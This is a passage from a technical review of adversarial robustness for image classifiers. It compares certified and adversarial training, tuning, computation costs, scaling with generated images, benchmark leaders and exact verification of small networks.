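| PGD, 5 steps | 6 | 37.3 | 18.2 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| N-FGSM | 2 | 37.8 | 7.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| IBP | 2 | 29.4 | 21.7 | 16.7 | 3.8 |
| Exp-IBP | 3 | 38.4 | 20.7 | 14.8 | 3.3 |

(Exp-IBP is a hybrid that multiplies powers of the attack loss and the IBP loss instead of adding the two. Here its attack is a single N-FGSM step.)

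At radius 24/255, IBP training beat ten-step PGD training by 1.6 points. A stronger attack cannot reverse this result, because IBP's bounds prove 16.6% of the test images safe, which is more than the PGD network classified correctly under AutoAttack. At 16/255, the two methods were too close to separate.

The lead at 24/255 has little practical value, though, because none of these networks does much better there than a classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label. Such a classifier is right 10% of the time under any attack. At 8/255, where the scores are high enough to be of some use, PGD training was almost 11 points ahead of IBP. On CIFAR-100, PGD training was ahead even at the largest radius, which De Palma and colleagues attribute to the larger number of classes.

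The Exp-IBP result is perhaps the more useful one. On CIFAR-10, Exp-IBP was more robust than five-step PGD training at every radius and took about half the computation per step. De Palma and colleagues got this result by tuning the weight on the IBP loss for empirical robustness. Earlier papers had tuned it for certified accuracy, which is one reason certified methods had looked worse under attack. At 8/255, IBP could certify nothing at the setting that worked best, so the bound helped as a penalty during training but provided no guarantee.

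De Palma and colleagues also point to earlier results that favour certified training. Gowal and colleagues reported that IBP was more robust than adversarial training on shallow networks with long schedules, including on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. An appendix by De Bartolomeis and colleagues contains similar results, despite their main conclusion, although its schedules and optimisers differed between methods. The 240-epoch PGD teacher lost its lead over the certified student, which makes the disagreement seem less puzzling. At 8/255, the ranking depends on the network, the schedule and what the researchers tuned for.

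### How much tuning matters

Certified methods may also have looked worse than they are because nobody had tuned them properly. Earlier papers usually reported one setting per method. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, ran an automated search over the settings of four methods, with 300 training runs for each method and task. They looked for the whole range of best compromises between clean and certified accuracy, meaning settings where neither can be improved without lowering the other.

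The table compares some of their results with those of CTBench, an earlier benchmark that had already tuned the methods by grid search. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Task | Method | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 80.2 / 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.5 / 35.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
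| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.3 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.6 / 21.0 | 42.1 / 27.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 36.0 / 27.7 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

At small radii, some of the gains are larger than those new methods usually bring. SABR gained 11.5 points of clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet without any change to the method. Tuned MTL-IBP reaches 30.7% certified accuracy on the same dataset, more than the newer AD-CERT. This is only 2.5 points below the accuracy that Melis and colleagues' adversarially trained teacher keeps under AutoAttack.

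At a radius of 8/255, tuning hardly changed certified accuracy. When tuned, plain IBP, which dates from 2018, reaches 35.4% and AD-CERT 35.8%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled and that research should concentrate on them. Most work on adversarial training also uses 8/255, so developers are most likely to compare the two approaches at that radius.

Some of the improvement is not real, however, because Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings by the scores on the test images. They did this to make their results comparable with earlier papers that had done the same. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images held back for tuning, the results were almost always worse. The smaller training set may account for part of the drop, but Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the field's published scores substantially overestimate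 how well these networks do on new images.

### Counting the computation

De Bartolomeis and colleagues write that practitioners favour adversarial training because it is simple and computationally efficient. Whether it is efficient depends on whether one counts the computation needed to train the network, prove it robust or make predictions.

A training step often takes less computation with IBP than with PGD. Melis and colleagues count an IBP step as twice the computation of an ordinary step, compared with 11 times for ten-step PGD training. A hybrid with K attack steps has to compute both the attack and the bounds, so each training step takes K + 2 times the computation of an ordinary one.

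The length of the schedule can reverse this order. De Bartolomeis and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks against ten-step attacks for 150 epochs, which takes as much computation as 150 × 11 = 1,650 epochs of ordinary training. Their IBP schedule ran for 2,000 epochs, the first 100 of them ordinary, which is equivalent to 100 + 1,900 × 2 = 3,900 ordinary epochs, more than twice as many. But Fast-IBP needed only 160 epochs, equivalent to about 320 ordinary ones, a fifth of the figure for adversarial training. Adversarial training can also use a short schedule. Thirty epochs of ten-step PGD are equivalent to 330 ordinary epochs, almost the same as Fast-IBP.

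The next table puts the three kinds of cost side by side for CIFAR-10. One pass means running the network once on one image.

| Method | Training step | Epochs | Proof for one image | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 10 steps | 11 | 30 to 150 | Usually fails, even with 1,000 seconds | 1 pass |
| N-FGSM training | 2 | 30 to 160 | Usually fails | 1 pass |
| IBP training | 2 | 160 to 2,000 | About 2 passes where the IBP bound is enough | 1 pass |
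| AD-CERT | About 3 at 8/255, 10 at 2/255 | 160 to 240 | 4 to 26 seconds on average | 1 pass |
| Randomized smoothing | About 1 | As for ordinary training | About 100,000 passes | Hundreds or thousands of passes |

AD-CERT also needs a trained teacher and one extra forward pass through it at every step. It uses fewer attack steps at 8/255 than at 2/255 because Melis and colleagues found that a single step was enough at 8/255.

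Their measured times show how much of a hybrid method's computing time goes to training and how much to proof. All runs used part of one A100 graphics card, and each test set has 10,000 images.

| Task | Training | Certifying the test set | Average per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.3 hours | 13 minutes | 0.08 seconds |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.1 hours | 14.8 hours | 5 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7.4 hours | 72.5 hours | 26 seconds |
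| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4.4 hours | 9.9 hours | 4 seconds |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 24.9 hours | 42.8 hours | 15 seconds |

In four of the five cases, the proofs took longer than the training. They took longest on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the network was harder to verify because the IBP term had a weight of only 0.01, compared with 0.5 at 8/255.

Some of that computation is avoidable. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to certify the CIFAR-10 networks they had trained with MTL-IBP at 2/255, using a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours, and the same settings still ranked highest. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using ever longer limits to certify a few more images.

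Adversarially trained networks also take time to evaluate. A full AutoAttack run on an older graphics card can last about as long as these proofs did at 8/255. But a developer can skip that run without changing the defence, whereas a hybrid network has no guarantee without the proofs.

### Accuracy for the same computation

IBP steps take little computation, so adversarial training is more efficient only if it gives more robustness for the same computation. N-FGSM and IBP allow this comparison because their training steps are about equally demanding, and De Palma and colleagues trained the same network for 160 epochs with each. At radius 8/255, N-FGSM reached 37.8% accuracy against AutoAttack and IBP reached 29.4%. At 16/255 and 24/255, IBP was far ahead because catastrophic overfitting had ruined N-FGSM training. Adversarial training therefore gives more robustness for the same computation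 at the usual radius of 8/255, but the version that takes the least computation is unreliable at larger radii.

Han and Kim report training times for a small CIFAR-10 network at 2/255. IBP took 77 minutes and MTL-IBP 183, while their own method, which uses adversarial training and linear functions, took 39. Their method reached 73.2% clean accuracy and 51.6% certified accuracy, compared with 61.5% and 49.5% for IBP. MTL-IBP had a higher certified accuracy, 57.0%, but slightly lower clean accuracy than their method.

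Han and Kim say these times confirm that certified training is slow because of bound propagation. The pass counts suggest that longer schedules matter at least as much, since computing the bounds adds only about as much computation to each step as a single-step attack. The 39 minutes may also leave out the adversarial training that produced the starting network.

Adversarial training has a clearer advantage on large inputs and large networks. De Bartolomeis and colleagues could not run the parallel-line bounds even on Tiny ImageNet, while single-step adversarial training takes hours on the full ImageNet. Randomized smoothing scales to ImageNet, but it needs extra passes through the network for each prediction. For a service that classifies millions of images a day, those passes would soon use more compute than any saved in training. Networks trained with IBP don't need the extra passes, so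 this is a drawback of smoothing, not of certified training in general.

### Why developers choose adversarial training

Most developers who want a robust classifier accept the lack of a guarantee. De Palma and colleagues write that robustness to strong attacks is generally considered enough for many practical uses, and that the field still relies on it because verifiers are loose and do not scale.

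Official guidance leaves the decision to the developer. The US standards agency NIST publishes a reference work on attacks against AI systems and defences against them. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists trade-offs between the attributes of trustworthy AI among the field's key challenges, along with theoretical limits on robustness and the difficulty of evaluation. It makes no recommendation about how much risk is acceptable, because this depends heavily on the application. NIST released a draft of the next edition in November 2026, which is open for comment until December 18. The draft has the same aim of describing attacks and ways to mitigate them.

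Which network is better can depend on how often attackers alter its inputs, which varies by application. As a rough calculation, take Melis and colleagues' two networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an adversarially trained teacher and a certified student, and suppose someone finds an attack that fools the teacher on every image. If attackers alter a share q of the inputs, the teacher is right on 73.55(1 − q) per cent of all inputs and the student on at least 53.69(1 − q) + 35.84q per cent. The student is then guaranteed to make fewer mistakes overall only if q is above about 0.36. If AutoAttack's estimate of the teacher's robustness is right, the teacher makes fewer mistakes whatever the value of q.

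This counts all mistakes equally. In a system where one successful attack could do great harm, a developer may reasonably accept many more ordinary errors in exchange for proofs. The trade-off is small where certification reduces accuracy only slightly. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the certified student loses 0.2 points of clean accuracy, and the proofs for all 10,000 test digits take 13 minutes.

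## How far data, model size and computation have taken it

On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues keeps 44% accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. The best network in the RobustBench ranking keeps 74%. The attack used in training has hardly changed since 2017, and most of the improvement seems to have come from more training images, larger networks and more computation.

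### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020) that developers had been running adversarial training for too long. Training programs usually cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, at fixed points. Robust accuracy on test images jumped just after the first cut, then fell for most of the remaining epochs, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. This pattern, called robust overfitting, appeared on several datasets and under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 threat models. In ordinary training, extra epochs rarely reduce test accuracy this much, even when a network fits its training images perfectly.

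The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the weights from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. With early stopping, plain PGD training did about as well as TRADES and other methods that had seemed to improve on it. Croce and colleagues list the early-stopped network at 53.4% against AutoAttack and the TRADES network at 53.1%, although the early-stopped network is twice as wide. Training too long can greatly reduce robust accuracy, which probably explains why Melis and colleagues' 240-epoch PGD teacher did six points worse than their 30-epoch one.

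A network that improves on its training images while getting worse on new ones is usually memorising, and the standard remedy is more data. Rice and colleagues tried other remedies, such as penalising large weights and randomly changing the images, but none of them alone did much better than early stopping. Theory also suggested that more data was needed. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues had analysed an artificial problem with two overlapping clouds of points. A fixed number of examples was enough for good clean accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grew roughly with the square root of the number of input values. That square root is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

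### Images from diffusion models

*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal et al., 2021) trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and used them to generate millions more. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Zekai Wang et al., 2023) repeated this with a newer diffusion model. The table gives RobustBench's scores for four WideResNets with the same architecture and 267 million weights each.

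| Training images | Year | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 2020 | 85.3 | 57.1 |
| With extra real photographs | 2020 | 91.1 | 65.9 |
| With 100 million generated images | 2021 | 88.7 | 66.1 |
| With 50 million images from a better generator | 2023 | 93.3 | 70.7 |

The training recipes also differed, so the images may not explain the whole gain. Still, in 2021 generated images improved robustness about as much as real ones. Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy, so the trade-off between them is not fixed, at least when data is scarce.

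A classifier can learn more from a generator's images than from the 50,000 real images used to train the generator, probably because the generator fills in plausible images between and around the real ones. The classifier then rarely sees the same image twice, so it can't memorise the answers. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network entirely on generated images, and it reached 71.7% accuracy against AutoAttack.

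### A formula for the loss

To find out how much further this could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. They also varied the quality of the images, measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. An FID of zero means the statistics match. Their generators had FIDs from 35.5, which is poor, to 1.65.

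They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

L = A/Nᵃ + B′/Dᵇ + E′.

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The last term, E′, is the loss that remains however large both become. Image quality enters through the two marked constants:

B′ = B(1 + FID)ᵗ and E′ = E(1 + FID)ˢ.

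Poor images therefore do damage in two ways, by changing how much each additional image helps and by raising the lowest achievable loss. With perfect images, the formula reduces to the one researchers use for large language models.

Bartoldson and colleagues first used 40 training runs on images from their best generator to fit A, B, E and the exponents a and b. They then kept these fixed and used three other generator settings to fit s and t. The formula predicted the loss well for two generators not used in the fit. It failed when they included the worst images, so they also built a more complicated formula that covers all seven levels of image quality. The two formulas lead to similar conclusions.

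Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, compared with 6 × N × D for a language model. The factor is larger because an adversarial training step takes 9 times as much computation as an ordinary one, and because an image network applies each weight at many positions in the image, about 145 on average here (6 × 9 × 145 ≈ 7,822).

The formula gives the best balance between network size and data for a given amount of computation. With good images, the two should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the computation is best spent on a network about 3.0 times as large and 3.3 times as many images. By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for its dataset. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same total computation, scored about a point higher, at 71.6%. The smaller network also needs less computation for each prediction. Halving a network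 from its best size adds only about 10% to the training computation.

The largest run trained on 300 million different generated images mixed with the original photographs, and took more than 10²¹ operations. The resulting network reached 93.7% accuracy on clean images and 73.7% against AutoAttack, the latter three points above the previous record.

### What more computation would buy

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data and perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record run. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that 25,000 high-end graphics processors would need 3,000 years to do this. They conclude that scaling up the present method will not be enough and that progress depends on better training algorithms and architectures.

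The formula contains a constant whose fitted value is positive, so a plateau is inevitable. Its exact height, 90%, is less certain. For perfect images, meaning an FID of zero, the two formulas give lowest possible losses of 0.48 and 0.52, and nobody has trained on such images. The extrapolation also covers nine orders of magnitude and is based on one family of networks, one dataset and one training recipe. The evidence for diminishing returns is stronger, because they already appear within the range of the experiments.

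More data would probably not replace adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, nearly all without adversarial training. Their attacks included overlaid geometric patterns, added objects and style changes. Ten times as much data lowered the attacks' success rate by about 3 percentage points, while ten times as many weights lowered it by about 13. These attacks did not use the models' gradients, so they are much weaker than AutoAttack in that respect. RobustBench's ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network has 94.8% accuracy on clean images and 0% against AutoAttack.

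### Images that people also mislabel

One reason for a plateau below 100% could be that some attacked images no longer match their labels. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions and then the originals. The language model GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

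The people were right on about 64% of the attacked images. Assuming they would also have been right on all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted plateau.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

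This is a side effect of robustness. Tiny changes that mean nothing to a person are enough to fool an ordinary network, but to fool a robust one, the attack has to add features that look like another class. At radius 8/255, this is sometimes possible in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels. To get a perfect score, a network would have to call some of these pictures "horse" when people see a different animal. Such pictures can also arise during training, where they would teach the network wrong labels. Bartoldson and colleagues found early signs of this.

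Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimated score for people from 90.5% to 96.5%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. Invalid images account for only 28% of the network's errors. The rest are on images that people can still recognise.

The match between the human score and the predicted plateau is also less striking than it looks. The people did about 25% worse on the attacked images than on the originals, so they also got more than a tenth of the originals wrong. Roughly a third of their errors would therefore have occurred without any attack, because the pictures are small and blurry. The estimate is also rough because there were only three judges, all from the research team. The list of invalid images applies to only one network, since AutoAttack would alter the same photographs differently to fool another.

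### The leading scores

Bartoldson and colleagues' network still leads the CIFAR-10 ranking at 73.7%, the lowest accuracy that any known attack has reduced it to. On ImageNet at radius 4/255, the leader is MIMIR, a large transformer that first learns to fill in hidden parts of images, with 78.6% clean and 59.7% robust accuracy. Another transformer of the same design is 0.1 points behind. These rankings come from RobustBench, the list of models that Croce and colleagues last updated in early 2025, but the top has changed little since. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* noted that the newest model in RobustBench dated from 2024.

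A different model would lead if the ranking used AutoAttack alone. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) proposed an addition to already trained networks and reported AutoAttack accuracy of 75.3% on CIFAR-10 and 62.1% on ImageNet. The method removes small deviations of the values inside the network from their averages. If a neuron averages 2.0 and an image gives it 2.1, the network uses 2.0. The idea is that such deviations matter little for clean images but help an attacker.

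This also makes the network's response flat around the average, so the gradient there is zero, as with thermometer encoding. An attacker again needs BPDA, which uses a smooth substitute in the backward pass. RobustBench now lists lower scores for the method, and attributes those in the second and fourth rows below to AutoAttack's gradient attack combined with BPDA. The last column gives the score of a network with the same architecture but without the addition. All figures are percentages.

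| Task | Architecture | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, lowest known | Without MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28 | 73.10 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08 | 68.94 | 71.07 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WideResNet-70-16 | 87.28 | 84.33 | 84.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 44.78 | 42.25 | 42.66 |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | 62.12 | 58.92 | 59.56 |

The apparent gain disappears in every row. The method may not make networks weaker, because outsiders have probably attacked the plain networks less thoroughly, but no evidence remains that it makes them stronger. *VanillaBench* still uses the AutoAttack figures and calls MeanSparse the most robust model on each task, so anyone taking a leading score from a secondary source should check which attack produced it.

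The results for Wang's newer final layer need the same caution. In Wang's own shortened tests, the layer raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered its clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. The layer compares each image with an average for every class, computed partly from the other images in the batch, so the answer for one image can depend on which others are processed with it. Wang's tests allowed for the layer's effect on gradients, but other attacks could still lower its score. MeanSparse lost its lead only after attacks that its developers' main tests had not included.

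An addition called MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, has held up better, perhaps because it aims at clean accuracy. It reaches 95.2% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy is 69.7% under its developers' own adaptive attack, only 0.4 points below its AutoAttack score. Its robust network has the same architecture as Zekai Wang and colleagues' network, which has 93.3% clean and 70.7% robust accuracy. Compared with that network, MixedNUTS gains about two points of clean accuracy and loses one point of robust accuracy.

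### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks seldom report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* collected that figure for 184 of the 186 models in four RobustBench rankings. It found an exact match for only 90 of them and used a related architecture for the others. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

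| Task | All matches | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ radius 4/255 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, this means about two and a half times as many mistakes on ordinary images. Only two of the 184 models beat their ordinarily trained counterparts, each by 0.4 points.

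The averages include many older models, and the loss of clean accuracy has since shrunk. The average clean accuracy of newly listed CIFAR-10 models stayed between 84% and 89% from 2018 to 2022, then rose to 93% in 2023, by which time generated images were in wide use. The current leader's clean accuracy is 93.7%, which is 2.3 points below that of a much smaller ordinary WideResNet.

For the leading models, however, the comparison is biased in favour of adversarial training. *VanillaBench* took most of its CIFAR-10 scores for ordinary networks from the papers that introduced the architectures. Those networks were trained on 50,000 images, while the leading robust models also trained on millions of generated ones. For the largest networks, it had to use the score of a smaller one. An ordinary network of the same size, trained on the same images, might well do better. The ten most robust CIFAR-10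 models are on average 5.9 points behind the best ordinary classifiers of any design, and the ten most robust ImageNet models are 13.1 points behind.

### What robust networks still accept

Test scores describe how a network behaves close to real photographs. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) instead examines the whole space of possible images. It defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence.

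To sample the set for "cat", they started from random noise and changed it step by step to raise the probability of "cat", stopping at 90%. They repeated this from many starting points and measured in how many directions the results varied. One of their measures is the participation ratio,

(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance in one direction. If the variance is the same in every direction, the ratio equals the number of directions. With variances of 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18 = 2, because one direction dominates.

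For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, so the inputs it classified as cats with high confidence varied in almost every possible direction. Real photographs of one class had a ratio of only about 10. Most of the inputs looked like pure noise to a person. The ratio was also high for CLIP, a model trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. On full-sized images it was above 135,000 out of 150,528, and it was just as high when the caption was a string of random letters.

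Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, nearly all from RobustBench's list of robust models. More robust networks had lower dimensions, and the same trend appeared on ImageNet. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250, some 25 times that of real photographs. A few of their classes came closer to the ratio for photographs. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the ratios for deer, dog and horse were between 80 and 140, and some of the samples were recognisable animals.

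Their explanation is geometric. If the set of "cat" inputs extends in nearly every direction, it passes close to every image, including photographs of dogs, so a small change is enough to reach it. They support this with a simplified model in which the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. The average squared distance from a random image to it is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

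where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term arises because two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average when squared, and the ellipsoid has no extent in D − d directions in which to close that gap. As d rises from near zero to 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50.

In the simplified model, a higher dimension brings the set closer, but not close enough for attacks of the usual size to reach it. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while an attack at radius 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.74. The model therefore accounts for the direction of the effect but does not establish the cause of adversarial examples.

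The evidence from real networks is correlational. Nobody trained the 18 networks to have a lower dimension, and the robust ones differ from the ordinary one mainly in their adversarial training, which could produce both the robustness and the lower dimension. The more robust networks also tend to be larger and trained on more data.

The way of sampling may create part of the correlation as well. An ordinary network reaches 90% confidence after a tiny change to the starting noise, so its samples are still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. A robust network has to change the noise much more, and the samples become more alike. The measured dimension then partly reflects how hard it is to push the network to a chosen answer, which is close to what robustness means. The 90% threshold adds to this, because robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% confidence to photographs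 they classify correctly, while ordinary ones often give 95% or more. The same threshold therefore selects more extreme inputs from a robust network. (Salvatore and colleagues did check that starting from real photographs gives similar distances, so the choice of noise as a starting point is not the whole explanation.)

The samples are stronger evidence than the correlation because they show directly that even networks with 60% or 70% robust accuracy confidently assign labels to noise. Whether this is why attacks succeed is a separate question. To test it, researchers could train networks to reject such inputs without showing them adversarial examples near real photographs, then measure whether robust accuracy rises.

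## What the missing guarantee leaves open

An AutoAttack score measures how well a network withstands four attacks inside one perturbation ball. Someone may still find a better attack inside that ball, or change the image in a way the ball does not allow. In a game or another interactive setting, an opponent can study the finished system and train a new strategy against it. Attack scores seem fairly accurate for robustness inside the ball, at least where anyone can check them. Changes outside the ball and newly trained opponents have led to much larger losses, and certificates do little about either.

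### Where the exact answer is known

For very small networks, a verifier can replace the attack's estimate with the true robust accuracy. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the search for an adversarial example as a list of linear conditions in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. For a ReLU with output y, whose input x can range from a negative limit l to a positive limit u, the conditions are

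y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ x − l(1 − a),

where a is 0 or 1. If a is 0, the third condition forces y to be 0. If a is 1, the last one forces y to equal x. The conditions therefore describe the ReLU exactly, and a solver that runs to the end either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists.

Tjeng and colleagues obtained an answer for every MNIST test digit on the networks below. The first network was trained adversarially, and the others with Wong and Kolter's parallel-line bounds. Accuracies are percentages.

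| Training | ReLUs | ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after PGD | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 400 | 0.1 | 96.0 | 91.0 | 90.3 |
| Bounds | 4,804 | 0.1 | 98.1 | 95.9 | 95.6 |
| Bounds | 4,804 | 0.2 | 95.8 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Bounds | 4,804 | 0.3 | 88.6 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| Bounds | 4,804 | 0.4 | 73.9 | 60.8 | 51.0 |

PGD overestimated the adversarially trained network's robustness by 0.7 points. Its error grew with the radius and reached almost 10 points in the last row. PGD was much more likely to miss an adversarial example when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the ball. AutoAttack would probably have come closer to the true robustness, since it combines several attacks.

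In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) instead measured the size of the smallest successful perturbation. They used an even smaller MNIST network, with 72 hidden neurons, and looked for perturbations that would make it give each of the nine wrong labels to each of ten images. A strong gradient attack found perturbations that were on average about 12% larger than necessary under ℓ∞. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. The attack had usually started in the wrong direction. Random starting points hardly helped, but gradient descent found the true minimum when it started with a small step towards it.

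They then repeated the search on an adversarially trained version of the network. In the 35 cases that the verifier finished for both networks, the smallest successful ℓ∞ perturbation rose on average from 0.039 to 0.165. This proves that, after adversarial training, any successful attack on these images needed a perturbation about four times as large on average. The proof covers only a handful of digits and a tiny network, but it rules out the possibility that the training had merely blocked the known attacks.

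Later verifiers can handle somewhat larger networks. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) reports the following results for adversarially trained networks, with the verifier given up to 200 seconds per image.

| Network | ℓ∞ radius | Proved correct (%) | Upper bound from attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, MNIST | 0.3 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| Small, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
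| Larger, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 54.5 | 65.0 |

The attack scores on the two small networks can be off by at most one percentage point. An older verifier, β-CROWN, had proved only 71.0% and 45.5% of the same images robust, so most of the images it left undecided turned out to be robust too. De Bartolomeis and colleagues' warning about attack scores may still apply to larger networks, but the attack's error has been small wherever anyone has been able to check an adversarially trained network.

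### Why nobody can check the large networks

The undecided share grows quickly with the size of the network. It is 10.5 points for the larger CIFAR-10 network in the table, and nobody knows how much of that comes from the attack missing adversarial examples. There is even less evidence at the usual radius of 8/255. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) describes a small adversarially trained network that kept 30.6% accuracy under PGD, while a verifier could prove 18.0%. Its clean accuracy was only 46.9%, so we can infer little from it about networks that anyone would use.

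Adversarial training makes a network harder to verify. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with identical architectures. The one trained with bounds took 3.5 seconds per image to verify, and the one trained against PGD took 136 seconds. Much of the difference is due to the number of unstable ReLUs, which was about 121 per image in the first network and 546 in the second. Even with 20 minutes per image, the solver could only place the second network's robust accuracy between 92.8% and 95.8%.

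The common ten-times-wider version of the 28-layer WideResNet, a mid-sized architecture in work on adversarial training, has about 2.3 million ReLUs for a CIFAR-10 image. If only one in ten were unstable, the verifier would have to handle about 230,000, over 400 times as many as in the MNIST network it could not finish verifying. The best-scoring robust networks are even larger.

Bosman, Berger and colleagues reached the same limit in practice in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, where they tried to find the largest safe radius for each image. Complete verification required too much computation to give dependable results for their convolutional CIFAR-10 networks. Competition benchmarks now include image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million weights, but on one such CIFAR-100 benchmark the 2025 verifier proved only 62.5% of the selected cases safe, while attacks showed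 that at most 84.0% could be safe. Melis and colleagues' adversarially trained teacher, for which the verifier proved nothing, is a more typical case.

For large networks, confidence in the score comes from the method's good record against outside attackers and from an analogy with small networks. The analogy is reasonable because both are trained against the same attack, but it could fail if large networks develop forms of gradient masking that small ones do not.

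### Attacks outside the ball

Even a perfect score at one radius implies little about robustness at a larger one. Durgule's clothing classifier trained at radius 0.1 lost most of its robustness at 0.2, while the one trained at 0.2 did well at both.

On harder images, developers pay for the extra radius. The 2020 verification study compared two versions of a small CIFAR-10 network, one trained at a radius of 2.2/255 and the other at 4.4/255. The larger radius lowered clean accuracy from 68.7% to 56.4%. It also lowered accuracy under PGD at 2/255, from 53.8% to 49.4%, so a developer who prepares for a stronger attacker may end up worse off against a weaker one. (The second network was far easier to verify, however. Simple linear programming proved 38.9% of images safe, compared with 5.8% for the first.)

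Changing the norm causes a different problem, because networks rely on different features to resist perturbations measured in different norms. Suppose a linear classifier can use 101 pixel values to tell two classes apart. On a given image, one value lies 0.4 from the midpoint between the classes, and each of the other 100 lies 0.1 from it.

- A classifier that looks only at the strong value withstands any attack up to a radius of 0.4, under ℓ∞ or ℓ2.
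- A classifier that adds up the 100 faint values withstands ℓ2 attacks up to a radius of 1.0, because the attacker has to spread the change over all of them. But it withstands ℓ∞ attacks only up to 0.1.

If the attacker may choose between an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, each classifier fails against one of the two attacks. A mixture that gives the strong value 60 times the weight of each faint one withstands both, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.21 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.56. However, its ℓ∞ radius is about half that of the first classifier, and its ℓ2 radius is about half that of the second.

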